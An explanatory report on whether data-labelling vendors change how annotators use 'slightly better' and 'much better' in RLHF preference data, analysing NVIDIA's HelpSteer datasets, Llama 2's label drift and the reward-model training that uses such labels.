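# How data-labelling firms affect preference strength labels and the reward models trained on them

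## What preference strength labels are and who collects them

A preference strength label records how much better a person thinks one AI answer is than another, usually as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". AI developers buy these labels in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a language model's answers and the model then learns to write the kind of answer they chose. These people, called annotators, often work through a separate labelling firm, or vendor, which recruits, trains and pays them and checks their work. Each vendor has its own way of doing this, which could change how readily its annotators say "much better".

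### One comparison, start to finish

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of human preference data released together with the method behind it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons in the newest of these datasets. For each comparison, two different language models from a pool of 17 answer a prompt from a real chatbot conversation. An annotator reads both answers, rates each one on five qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and then compares them. The annotator may use a search engine but not a chatbot, and has to justify the choice in a sentence or two.

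NVIDIA's written guidelines contain a handy example. A user asks who won Euro 2024, the football tournament. The first answer is Spain, on 13 July in Munich. The second is England, on 14 July in Berlin. The first answer gets the date and the city wrong, while the second gets only the winner wrong, but the winner is what the user asked about. The guidelines therefore put the first answer ahead. How far ahead is up to the annotator, who picks from this scale:

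| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | first answer much better |
| −2 | first answer better |
| −1 | first answer slightly better |
| 1 | second answer slightly better |
| 2 | second answer better |
| 3 | second answer much better |
| −100 | neither response is valid |

The −100 is a code, not a score, for pairs of responses so bad that picking a winner is pointless. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they left out a zero, or "equally good", to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences.

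Many preference datasets don't record strength. According to Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, a preference dataset needs at minimum a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. For the football question, that label would show only that the annotator preferred the first answer, and it would be the same if the first answer merely had tidier paragraphs. A strength label is supposed to distinguish those two cases.

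Lambert contrasts two alternatives to HelpSteer's scale. One has five points with a tie in the middle, as on the public leaderboard LMArena, and the other, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, has eight points and no tie. An annotator who sees no difference between two answers can pick the middle of the five-point scale, but on HelpSteer's scale has to call one of them "slightly better". That label therefore covers both small real differences and arbitrary choices between answers that seemed equal.

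NVIDIA asks three to five people to judge each pair independently, then averages the three labels that are closest together and rounds the result. If four annotators give the football answers −3, −2, −2 and 1, NVIDIA keeps −3, −2 and −2, which average −2.33, and rounds to −2. If the three closest labels span more than two points, NVIDIA discards the pair. In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. NVIDIA also doesn't train on pairs whose average rounds to 0, even if the labels are close enough together, as with −1, −1 and 1. In the 2024 dataset, the two-point limit removed 10% of pairs, and 22% of samples ended up with a label of 0.

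Three labels that favour different answers can stay within two points of each other only if each is −1 or 1, and the average of any such mix rounds to 0. So whenever three labels are kept for training, they all favour the same answer and can differ only in strength.

### From choices to scores

The developer uses the surviving comparisons to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. NVIDIA makes one by taking an ordinary language model and adding a layer that produces a score. Nobody supplies the correct score for any answer. The training data contain only comparisons, and the bridge from comparisons to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

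P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the difference between them is the reward gap. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

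Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. It does this by minimising a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

This training method ignores preference strength, so "much better" and "slightly better" count the same. The reward model can still learn larger score gaps for some pairs than for others, because it learns how often people choose one kind of answer over another. If they choose it 95 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is about 2.9. If they choose it 60 times in 100, the gap is about 0.4. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains this way, reducing each label to a chosen and a rejected answer. NVIDIA is an exception, with a loss function that gives stronger labels more weight. A vendor's habits in using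 "slightly" and "much" can therefore directly affect a reward model only if the developer uses strength, whether in the loss function or in deciding which pairs to keep.

The last step needs no annotators. The policy (the language model that the developer wants to improve) writes several answers to each prompt; NVIDIA uses four. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. NVIDIA's algorithm compares each answer's score with the average of the other three, so a bigger difference in reward produces a bigger update to the policy.

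### What the vendor does

NVIDIA hired two vendors for HelpSteer3. Scale AI handled the general, science and coding prompts, and Translated handled the multilingual ones. Together they used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The wider market in 2026 includes several other large firms. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's first-half revenue at $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and lists Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI as competitors. *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* (Palazzolo) adds Turing, Invisible and Appen.

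Clients sometimes switch between data-labelling firms. Business Insider reported that after Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in 2025, some of Scale's clients stopped working with it, and Mercor and other firms took over the work. A developer that switches firms can end up with a dataset labelled by two different workforces.

Vendors first recruit workers, and they draw them from many backgrounds. Nieman Lab reports that the data company Outlier messaged a journalism graduate with no experience of data work through her university's job portal. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with day jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

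凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. An AI system interviewed her for Mercor, and the job offer required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Managers never told her whose model she was helping to train, and reviewers checked the finished work. The project stopped two days after she started. Her next offer was to rate chatbot conversations on matters such as tone, and she had 45 minutes between signing the contract and the onboarding call, on a Sunday evening. This is one worker at one firm, but her experience suggests that labellers may get little time to learn what "much better" means.

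Other projects screen annotators more carefully. For the first HelpSteer dataset, annotators had to complete a training course and pass preliminary assignments before they could join. For HelpSteer3, science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators needed fluency in the language.

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys. But according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, an average of only roughly $133 a day each. Scale AI sets its rates by project, skill and local cost of living, while Translated promises at least the local minimum wage.

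Annotators' work is also checked. *Surge gains from independence and quality*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes clients of Surge AI who set the worker requirements themselves and then monitor accuracy on tasks with a known answer (gold questions), agreement between annotators, and a trust rating for each worker. Annotators who do badly can be removed. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement in HelpSteer3 partly to filtering out under-performers, and Translated lets annotators formally appeal against bad ratings.

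Outsiders see very little of this. NVIDIA published its rating scale, full written guidelines, rule for combining labels, entry requirements and vendors' names, but hardly any other client publishes this much. Shen and colleagues noted in 2024 that technical reports on leading models stressed the quality of preference data but gave few or no details about it. Lambert writes that client and vendor agree on detailed instructions after signing a contract, and that the client normally keeps these instructions private. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. Contracts also often limit the client's right to release the data.

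Even NVIDIA, which is relatively open, discloses little about how its vendor managed annotators. Its paper describes pay policies but gives no hourly rates, and its researchers could only guess at how Scale AI had trained annotators to use the rating scale. Explaining a difference between two vendors' labels would require knowing their pay rates, training feedback and rules for removing annotators.

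### Do strength labels carry information?

All this would matter little if strength labels were noise. One test is to ask the same people the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, did this with participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific at $14 an hour. They compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

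| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

As one would hope, people are more likely to repeat their choice when they said "much better" the first time. The 58.6% repeat rate is also better than it looks, because a switch to "about the same" counts as a failure to repeat. In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were ties, and a person who answered at random with that share of ties would match the earlier choice only about 41% of the time. Because slight preferences were repeated less often, the researchers dropped them and fit their reward model to the 291 clear ones.

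But the sample is so small that the result is only suggestive. If four more of the 29 slight preferences had held, the two rates would have been almost equal. A standard 95% interval for the difference of 15 percentage points runs from about −7 to +37, and even that is too narrow, because the 75 judgements come from only ten people.

HelpSteer2 offers a larger but less independent check. Its annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4 before comparing the two, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the final preference and the difference in helpfulness. The helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of the strongest preferences. The same people gave both judgements in the same sitting, so a good part of the correlation may come from annotators staying consistent with the ratings they had just given. Even so, it seems unlikely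 that they choose between "slightly" and "much" at random.

Neither result comes from comparing vendors. The Prolific participants judged by their own taste, without a labelling firm's training or review, and Scale AI supplied all the annotators for HelpSteer2. Repeatability also doesn't make labels comparable between people. An annotator who calls every winner "much better" could repeat those labels perfectly, but they would carry no information about strength.

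## What counts as a vendor effect

Suppose a developer sends the same 2,000 answer pairs to two vendors in the same week, with the same written guidelines, and compares the labels they return. The vendor effect is any difference too large to be due to chance, which must come from the vendors, including the people they hired.

If labelling everything twice costs too much, the developer can randomly assign each pair to one vendor. With 1,000 pairs each, chance alone will rarely move the share of "much better" labels by more than about four percentage points. But the developer can then compare only averages. If both vendors label every pair, the developer can also see which pairs one vendor labels "better" and the other "slightly better".

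Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, used a similar design for a different task. They gave the same 2,000 Amazon reviews to two vendors, whose workers had to write down what the customer used the product for, if the review said. One vendor found a use in about 24% of reviews and the other in about 18%. The researchers, who labelled the same reviews themselves as experts, found one in about 30%. They then fine-tuned the same small language model on each set of labels and scored its output against reference answers. The model scored 0.296 and 0.179 when trained on the vendors' labels, and 0.598 when trained on the experts' labels.

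So two vendors can return clearly different labels for identical material. This is weaker evidence about strength labels, because finding a use in a review takes careful reading as well as judgement, and tired workers would miss more uses. The researchers also valued direct contact with vendors as a way to improve the work during the project. Such conversations can leave two vendors with different instructions even if both start from the same text.

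*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a family of language models from Meta, reports that different vendors and annotation platforms can lead to "markedly different" model performance. This observation is about example answers for the model to imitate rather than preference labels, and the paper gives no figures for it.

### What else can change with the vendor

Most comparisons between vendors don't isolate the vendor's effect, because more than the vendor differs. In HelpSteer3, the two vendors worked on different prompts, in different languages, with partly different instructions. Wang and colleagues list both easier prompts and vendor training as possible causes of the difference in labels.

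The most obvious problem is that vendors may receive different kinds of answer pairs. If one vendor compares answers from a strong model and a weak one, while another compares answers from two models of similar ability, the first should return more "much better" labels even if all the annotators use the scale identically.

The client's instructions and the scale can also differ. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure". NVIDIA's scale combines the last two categories into "slightly better", so we couldn't learn anything about the firms that collected the two datasets by comparing the share of "slightly better" labels in each.

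The effects of language and country are harder to predict. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (Kaplan and Zhao, 2025) describes an earlier study that checked people's ratings of their own health against an objective health index. Older adults were somewhat more likely to report good health than younger adults with similar limitations, but language, income and education rarely changed how people used the scale. Rating your own health is very different from comparing chatbot answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that annotators who speak different languages mean different things by "much better".

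When the survey researcher Tom Smith studied disagreements between Harris polls and the General Social Survey over public confidence in leaders, he warned that separating the effects of the date and the polling organisation is difficult or even impossible when both change. He therefore looked for cases where different organisations had asked the identical question at about the same time. In *The Importance of House Effects for Repeated Public Opinion Surveys*, Schumann, Shamon and Hake (2020) list timing, question design and target population among the reasons, besides the polling organisation, why surveys on the same topic diverge. To deal with these, they commissioned two German agencies at the same time. A developer could do the same with two vendors, and more easily, because an answer pair doesn't change from week to week as public opinion does, although annotators' expectations of chatbots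 might.

### When vendors hire different people

If one vendor hires retired teachers and another hires graduate students, and the teachers choose "much better" more often, the difference could be an effect of the vendor or just a reflection of how retired teachers label.

Survey researchers face this question when they compare telephone surveys with web surveys. *How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement of Demographic Key Indicators?* distinguishes a selection effect, in which the survey mode changes who takes part, from a measurement effect, in which it changes how people answer. An experiment on the measurement effect would need the same respondents to answer in both modes, according to *Estimation of unobservable selection effects in on-line surveys through propensity score matching*. That study instead compared web respondents with similar telephone respondents who also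 used the internet.

Whether differences between labellers count as a vendor effect should depend on who chose the labellers. If a vendor decided to hire teachers, the teachers' habits are part of the vendor effect. If the developer asked one vendor for Korean speakers and another for English speakers, any difference between those groups results from the developer's choice. A vendor effect includes only what would change if the developer gave the same job, with the same language requirement, to the other vendor.

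This definition is right for a developer choosing between vendors, but it doesn't distinguish differences caused by training or pay from those with other causes. Suppose annotators in one country call 20% of winners "much better" and annotators in another call 10% "much better", whichever firm employs them. A vendor with 80% of its workforce in the first country would label 18% of winners "much better", and a vendor with 20% of its workforce there would label 12%. The whole six-point difference is a vendor effect because it comes from hiring, but copying the first vendor's training course would not reproduce it.

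To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to recruit one group of people and randomly assign them to the two vendors' courses. Comparing annotators from the same country or profession costs less, but it is weaker evidence because vendors keep selecting people after hiring them. Low pay makes some annotators quit and quality checks remove others, so the group still working in the third month may label differently from the group that started, even if no individual's habits changed.

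### Direction and strength

Vendors can disagree about which answer is better, or only about how much better it is. Two annotators who rate the Euro 2024 answers −1 and −3 differ in strength, while two who rate them −1 and 1 differ in direction.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe how a difference in direction can arise. Each answer has a true value r, and each annotator adds a personal bias b. The annotator picks the first answer if

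r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂

If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. An annotator who likes long answers has a positive bias b for them, which can outweigh a small difference in r. A vendor whose training encouraged that taste would change the winner in some close pairs, while one that only encouraged annotators to say "much" more readily would change no winners.

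The average signed label is a poor test for changes in direction. If the order of the two answers is random, labels from a vendor whose annotators prefer long answers and labels from a vendor whose annotators prefer short ones will both average about zero. To see the difference, the developer has to compare the two vendors' labels pair by pair.

A change in strength may also do less harm. Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best of several answers requires only that the reward model rank them correctly, so the rewards can be rescaled as long as their order stays the same. This limits the harm only if the change in strength doesn't alter the reward model's ranking and the developer doesn't use the size of the reward gaps. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning algorithm does use it.

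### A model with cut points

Two vendors can agree on every winner and still produce very different data, as a simple model shows. In the model, each pair has a quality gap d, which is positive if the second answer is better and negative if the first is. Each vendor has its own cut points, c₁ and c₂, which all its annotators share. They say "slightly better" if |d| is below c₁, "better" if it is between c₁ and c₂, and "much better" if it is above c₂.

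*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using the reward gap in place of d and learning the cut points from the labels during training. In most of the tests, forcing the cut points to be symmetric around zero gave better reward models than letting the two sides differ. This fits the assumption that annotators use the same standard whichever answer wins.

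Now let the quality gaps follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Vendor A has cut points of 0.3 and 1.2, while vendor B, whose annotators are more cautious, has 0.8 and 1.8. Vendor A's share of "slightly better" labels is the probability that |d| is below 0.3, which is 2Φ(0.3) − 1, or 23.6%. (Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.) The other shares follow in the same way:

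| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 24% | 58% |
| Better | 53% | 35% |
| Much better | 23% | 7% |
| Mean strength (1 to 3) | 1.99 | 1.50 |

The two vendors give different labels to half of the pairs, though never more than one step apart.

On the signed scale from −3 to 3, vendor A's histogram has two peaks, with about 27% of its labels at each of −2 and 2 and roughly 12% at each of the other four scores. Vendor B's labels cluster near the centre, with 29% at each of −1 and 1, 18% at each of −2 and 2, and only 4% at each of −3 and 3. Both vendors labelled the same answers, so the histograms don't differ because vendor A received more lopsided pairs.

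Real annotators are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency can make labels look stronger. If vendor A's annotators misjudge each gap by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gaps they perceive have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. With the same cut points, the share of "much better" labels then rises from 23% to 28%. A high share of strong labels might therefore reflect sloppy work, although combining several annotators' labels, as NVIDIA does, should reduce this effect.

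### Why the histogram isn't enough

It would be convenient to run the calculation backwards and read a vendor's cut points off its histogram. This doesn't work. Double vendor A's cut points to 0.6 and 2.4, and give this stricter vendor pairs whose quality gaps are twice as spread out, with a standard deviation of 2. The share of "slightly better" is now

P(|d| < 0.6) = P(|d|/2 < 0.3) = 23.6%

which is what it was before, and the other two shares don't change either. The histogram depends only on the cut points divided by the spread. These annotators need twice as large a gap before they say "much better", yet their histogram is indistinguishable from vendor A's.

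Afsharrad and colleagues ran into a related problem in training. Multiplying all the rewards and cut points by the same positive number leaves every reward gap on the same side of every cut point. If the model already fits all the labels, larger numbers also keep lowering the training loss, so the rewards and cut points can grow without limit. The researchers had to add a penalty on large cut points, so the size of the learned cut points partly depends on the penalty they chose.

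The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because vendors with the same labelling habits can produce different histograms if they label different pairs. Suppose vendor A keeps its original cut points, but only 31% of its pairs have the original spread of quality gaps. The other 69% come from easy prompts on which most models do about equally well, so their quality gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.27. Vendor A would then return 58% "slightly better", 35% "better" and 7% "much better", the same percentages as vendor B.

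Kaplan and Zhao's general result is that, without restricting how far cut points can differ between two groups, researchers can't tell whether a change in the labels comes from the cut points or from the thing people are rating. Researchers therefore add assumptions. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026), which deals with ratings from different cultures, describes setting one group's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, then measuring the other groups relative to it. This method fixes the units, but it can't show whether two vendors share the same cut points.

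For some comparisons, Kaplan and Zhao need only assume that one group's cut points are all higher or all lower than the other's by the same amount. Even this assumption fails for vendors A and B, because B's positive cut points on the signed scale are higher than A's and its negative ones are lower. An analyst who made this assumption would wrongly conclude that vendor A's pairs had a wider spread of quality.

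Giving both vendors the same pairs solves the problem without any of these assumptions, because the quality gaps are then the same for both and can't explain a difference in the labels.

### How Llama 2's labels changed over time

Meta collected more than 1.4 million preference comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. As the chat model improved, annotators compared answers from newer versions of it. Over the batches, the share of comparisons labelled "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply, while the share labelled "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues, who plot the change in an appendix, attribute it to the better models, since annotators find it hard to choose between two equally good answers.

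That explanation is plausible, and the cut-point model produces the same pattern. If the spread of quality gaps halves, vendor A's shares go from 24/53/23 to 45/53/2 without anyone changing how they use the scale.

But other things also changed over those 14 weeks. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta brought in more annotators and the existing ones got used to the work. Meta also moved annotators from simple prompts to harder ones. The average answer grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 259. New annotators might hedge more than experienced ones, and two long answers may be harder to tell apart than two short ones.

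One could check this by giving the week 14 annotators some pairs from week 1. If their labels were as strong as the original ones, the change in the answers would more likely be the cause. If their labels were weaker, the annotators' habits must have changed. The appendix doesn't describe such a test.

If Meta had switched vendors after week 7, the second vendor would probably have looked much more hesitant than the first, even if both used the scale the same way. The same risk exists in newer projects, such as the image and video preference data described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for which Meta updated the pool of competing models every week. A fair comparison of vendors on a project like that would need pairs from the same week.

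## The HelpSteer3 dataset: two vendors with different label patterns

Two vendors labelled HelpSteer3-Preference, and their labels look different at a glance. Scale AI's annotators labelled the General, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and Code subsets. Annotators from Translated labelled the Multilingual subset, which covers 13 languages other than English.

Wang and colleagues plotted the final labels of each subset as a histogram. All three Scale AI subsets have two peaks, near −2 and 2, so the winning answer is typically labelled "better". The Multilingual histogram has a single peak near 0.

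| Subset | Pairs | Mean label | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.042 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 0.023 | 2.056 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 1.923 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 1.700 |

Because the means are all close to 0, the standard deviation mostly measures how strong the labels are. It can't show how many peaks the distribution has. For example, labels spread evenly over all seven scores from −3 to 3 would have no peaks, but their standard deviation would be exactly 2, almost the same as General's.

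Code's labels have a much larger standard deviation than Multilingual's. To remove the difference, NVIDIA would have to change about 27% of all Code labels from "better" to "slightly better".

The difference between Code and Multilingual is too large to be explained by chance, even though the dataset has fewer distinct pairs than the table suggests. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports 36,299 training comparisons with a clear winner but only 22,756 different prompts, of which 22,112 had just one distinct pair of answers. Many rows must therefore repeat the same pair. But even if only half the pairs in each subset were distinct, the difference would still be about eight times its standard error.

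The peak near 0 is surprising because zeros arise only when slight preferences conflict, and they are rare in HelpSteer3 as a whole. Khorasani and colleagues removed the zeros, which were 2,160 of the 38,459 training comparisons (5.6%). If the Multilingual histogram peaks at exactly 0, at least a seventh of its labels must be zeros, since there are only seven possible scores. A seventh would be about half of all the zeros in the dataset, so zeros could make up at most 3.5% of the labels in the Scale AI subsets.

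### NVIDIA's two explanations

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators to give more strong judgments", while Translated's annotators hedge more often. They present this as a hypothesis and give no evidence about either firm's training. Implicit training could include, for example, a course whose examples mostly have an obvious winner, or reviewers who treat "slightly better" as a sign of laziness.

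Their alternative explanation is that the Multilingual prompts were easier. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered before April 2023. Chatbots were weaker then, especially outside English, so users may have kept their requests simple. Most models handle a simple request about equally well, so annotators would have had smaller differences to report.

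Either lower cut points at Scale AI or smaller quality gaps between the responses in Translated's pairs could produce the same histograms. Any evidence favoring one explanation has to come from how NVIDIA assembled the subsets.

For the older HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, NVIDIA used the same rating scale and much the same rule for combining labels, and Scale AI supplied all the annotators. Its labels have one peak, at 0, whereas they should have two peaks as well if Scale AI always trained people to judge strongly. The standard deviation across its 9,125 pairs is 1.719, and chance could account for the difference from Multilingual's 1.700.

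| | Vendor | Prompt source | Guidelines | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | HelpSteer3 | Two peaks, near −2 and 2 |
| STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | HelpSteer3 | Two peaks, near −2 and 2 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | HelpSteer3, with additions on code style | Two peaks, near −2 and 2 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | HelpSteer3, with additions on answer language | One peak, near 0 |
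| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT (over 95%) | HelpSteer2 | One peak, at 0 |

No single factor in the table, whether vendor, prompt source or guidelines, determines the shape alone. Both shapes appear in data labelled by Scale AI and in data with prompts from ShareGPT. Both also appear under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, which had only small additions for Code and Multilingual.

This doesn't rule out a combination of causes. For example, similar answers could have produced one of the two single peaks, and Translated's training the other.

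### What changed at Scale AI

Scale AI's labels changed a lot between the two projects. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs have a label of 0 and 33% are "slightly better". The standard deviation implies that roughly 28% are "better" and 17% "much better". In HelpSteer3, zeros would make up only 7% of Scale AI's labels even if every zero in the dataset came from its subsets.

Training is one possible reason, but NVIDIA also rewrote the guidelines and used a much larger workforce. The new guidelines tie the strength label to the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scale AI used about 1,000 annotators, all based in the United States, for the older dataset. The two HelpSteer3 vendors together used more than 6,400.

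The answers also changed between HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and this may be the most important difference. NVIDIA models wrote 86% of the answers in HelpSteer2, and the rest came from Mistral's Mixtral model and from people at Scale AI. At least 72% of the pairs therefore compared two NVIDIA models, often from related families. The 17 models in HelpSteer3 came from several companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed models of different sizes and abilities, as they explain in *HelpSteer3*, a companion paper about written feedback on the same answers.

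Answers from unrelated models probably differ more in quality, which would produce stronger labels without any change in training. It's hard to know how much more they differ, though. The NVIDIA models in HelpSteer2 ranged from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, so some of those pairs must also have differed a lot in quality.

HelpSteer2 is therefore evidence that Scale AI's annotators don't judge strongly on every project, but it isn't evidence against a vendor effect in HelpSteer3. A vendor can write a new training course for each project, and its client can ask for changes along the way. During HelpSteer2, for example, NVIDIA and Scale AI kept clarifying how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. Nothing published shows whether Scale AI gave its annotators different advice about preference strength for HelpSteer3. Either way, a developer who hired the firm to get strong preference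 labels might well not get them.

### Were the Multilingual prompts easier?

NVIDIA selected its English prompts for General and STEM from WildChat, a newer and much larger collection than ShareGPT, and chose to include more complex ones. It took the Code and Multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, sampling Code by programming language and Multilingual by natural language, without selecting for complexity. Code and Multilingual share a source and a sampling method, but only Code has two peaks.

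The prompt source may still explain part of the difference. General and STEM share a vendor, a prompt source, guidelines and nearly the same mix of countries, and their standard deviations differ by only 0.014. Code has the same vendor and guidelines as General but uses ShareGPT prompts, and its standard deviation is 0.12 lower, about a third of the gap between General and Multilingual. If the change of prompt source accounts for all of that 0.12, and would weaken labels equally in other languages, the other two-thirds of the gap needs another explanation.

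However, Code is an imperfect comparison. Coding answers may differ widely in quality even when the task is simple, because a program that crashes is worth very little next to one that runs. Requests in French or Korean could also be easier than coding requests from the same website. NVIDIA's explanation could therefore still hold in a narrower form, if the Multilingual prompts are easy for reasons that don't apply to Code.

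The companion paper contains some support for this. NVIDIA asked annotators to explain in English how helpful each answer was, and their explanations averaged 339 characters for Multilingual, 438 for General and 519 for Code. After reading some of them, Wang and colleagues concluded that multilingual prompts tended to be straightforward and needed little fact-checking, so annotators had less to write. The brief justifications for the preference labels were also shortest for Multilingual, at 144 characters against 223 to 247 for the Scale AI subsets.

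But people also write less in a second language, or when nobody sends short answers back for revision. We would expect shorter explanations if Translated asked less of its annotators than Scale AI did, so they aren't evidence for easy prompts over a vendor effect.

Other details fit the easy-prompt explanation less well:

- NVIDIA sampled HelpSteer2 prompts evenly across five levels of complexity and gave the highest level double weight, but the labels still peaked at 0. Choosing complex prompts evidently doesn't guarantee strong labels.
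- Small models often do much worse outside English, which should widen the quality gaps in Multilingual. The guidelines also told annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language. Both should lead to more "much better" labels.
- NVIDIA's final editing dataset includes 30% of the Multilingual answers, compared with 13% of the General ones. NVIDIA left out answers that most annotators had rated "perfectly helpful" or "not helpful". If the Multilingual prompts were so easy that most answers were perfect, one would expect fewer of them to qualify.

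The editing figures are the weakest of these clues, because NVIDIA may have ordered more editing from Translated. NVIDIA doesn't publish the mix of models for each subset, so outsiders can't tell how often Multilingual compared a weak model's answer with a strong one's. To show that the prompts were easier in the relevant sense, NVIDIA would need an independent measure of how much the answers differed.

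### Countries and languages

The two vendors drew on very different parts of the world. This table gives the share of each subset's annotators in selected countries.

| Country | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 58.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| United Kingdom | 16.9% | 17.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
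| Egypt | under 0.05% | none | 15.4% | none |
| China | none | none | none | 12.9% |
| South Korea | under 0.05% | none | under 0.05% | 7.1% |

Differences between annotators' countries do not explain the label patterns well. If Americans and Britons stated strong preferences and people elsewhere hedged, General and STEM would have two peaks and Multilingual one, as they do. But Code would look at least partly like Multilingual, because more than a third of its annotators were in India or Egypt and only a quarter in the United States, and it has two peaks. HelpSteer2 is stronger evidence against this explanation, because its annotators were all American and its labels have a single peak.

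Country could still have contributed, because Scale AI's subsets provide almost no evidence about annotators in East Asia. Scale AI had none in China and hardly any in South Korea, Japan or Taiwan. In the Multilingual subset, 30% of annotators were from those four places, and 48% of prompts are in Chinese, Korean or Japanese. If annotators working in these languages were much more cautious than the others, they could pull the whole histogram towards the middle.

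They would have to be very cautious, though. If the labels for the other ten languages were as strong as Code's, the Chinese, Korean and Japanese labels would need a standard deviation of about 1.4 to bring the subset's overall figure down to 1.700. That is well below the standard deviation of any subset NVIDIA reports. NVIDIA could check this by plotting the labels for each language separately, since it knows the language of every prompt. If the French and Spanish labels also peaked near 0, caution in East Asia couldn't be the main cause.

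That check wouldn't separate the effect of language from the effect of vendor, because Scale AI's part of the project was entirely in English and Translated handled everything else. Perhaps annotators at any firm become more hesitant when they apply English guidelines to answers in another language, or perhaps Translated encouraged its annotators to be careful. It's impossible to distinguish these explanations using NVIDIA's data, because the two firms never labelled the same pair.

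### Later studies and other datasets

The later work by Khorasani and colleagues tests the strength labels directly, but it doesn't compare vendors. They checked how often a third annotator agreed with two who had chosen the same answer. When the first two gave weak preferences, averaging 1.5 or less, the third agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. When their average was higher, the third agreed in all 3,929 cases.

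NVIDIA's filter guarantees this perfect score, so the score isn't evidence that strong labels are reliable. If two labels average more than 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3. If a third annotator preferred the other answer, their label would be at least three points away from that one. This would break NVIDIA's two-point limit, so such disagreements can't appear in the released data. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result depends on the other annotators agreeing, so it doesn't show universal agreement in HelpSteer3.

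Their training method could also hide a vendor difference. It estimates a separate scale for each prompt, which may reflect how uncertain people's judgements are, and uses the subject area as one of its inputs. In HelpSteer3, the subject area also identifies the vendor, so if Translated's annotators hedge out of habit, the method could treat their caution as a property of multilingual prompts.

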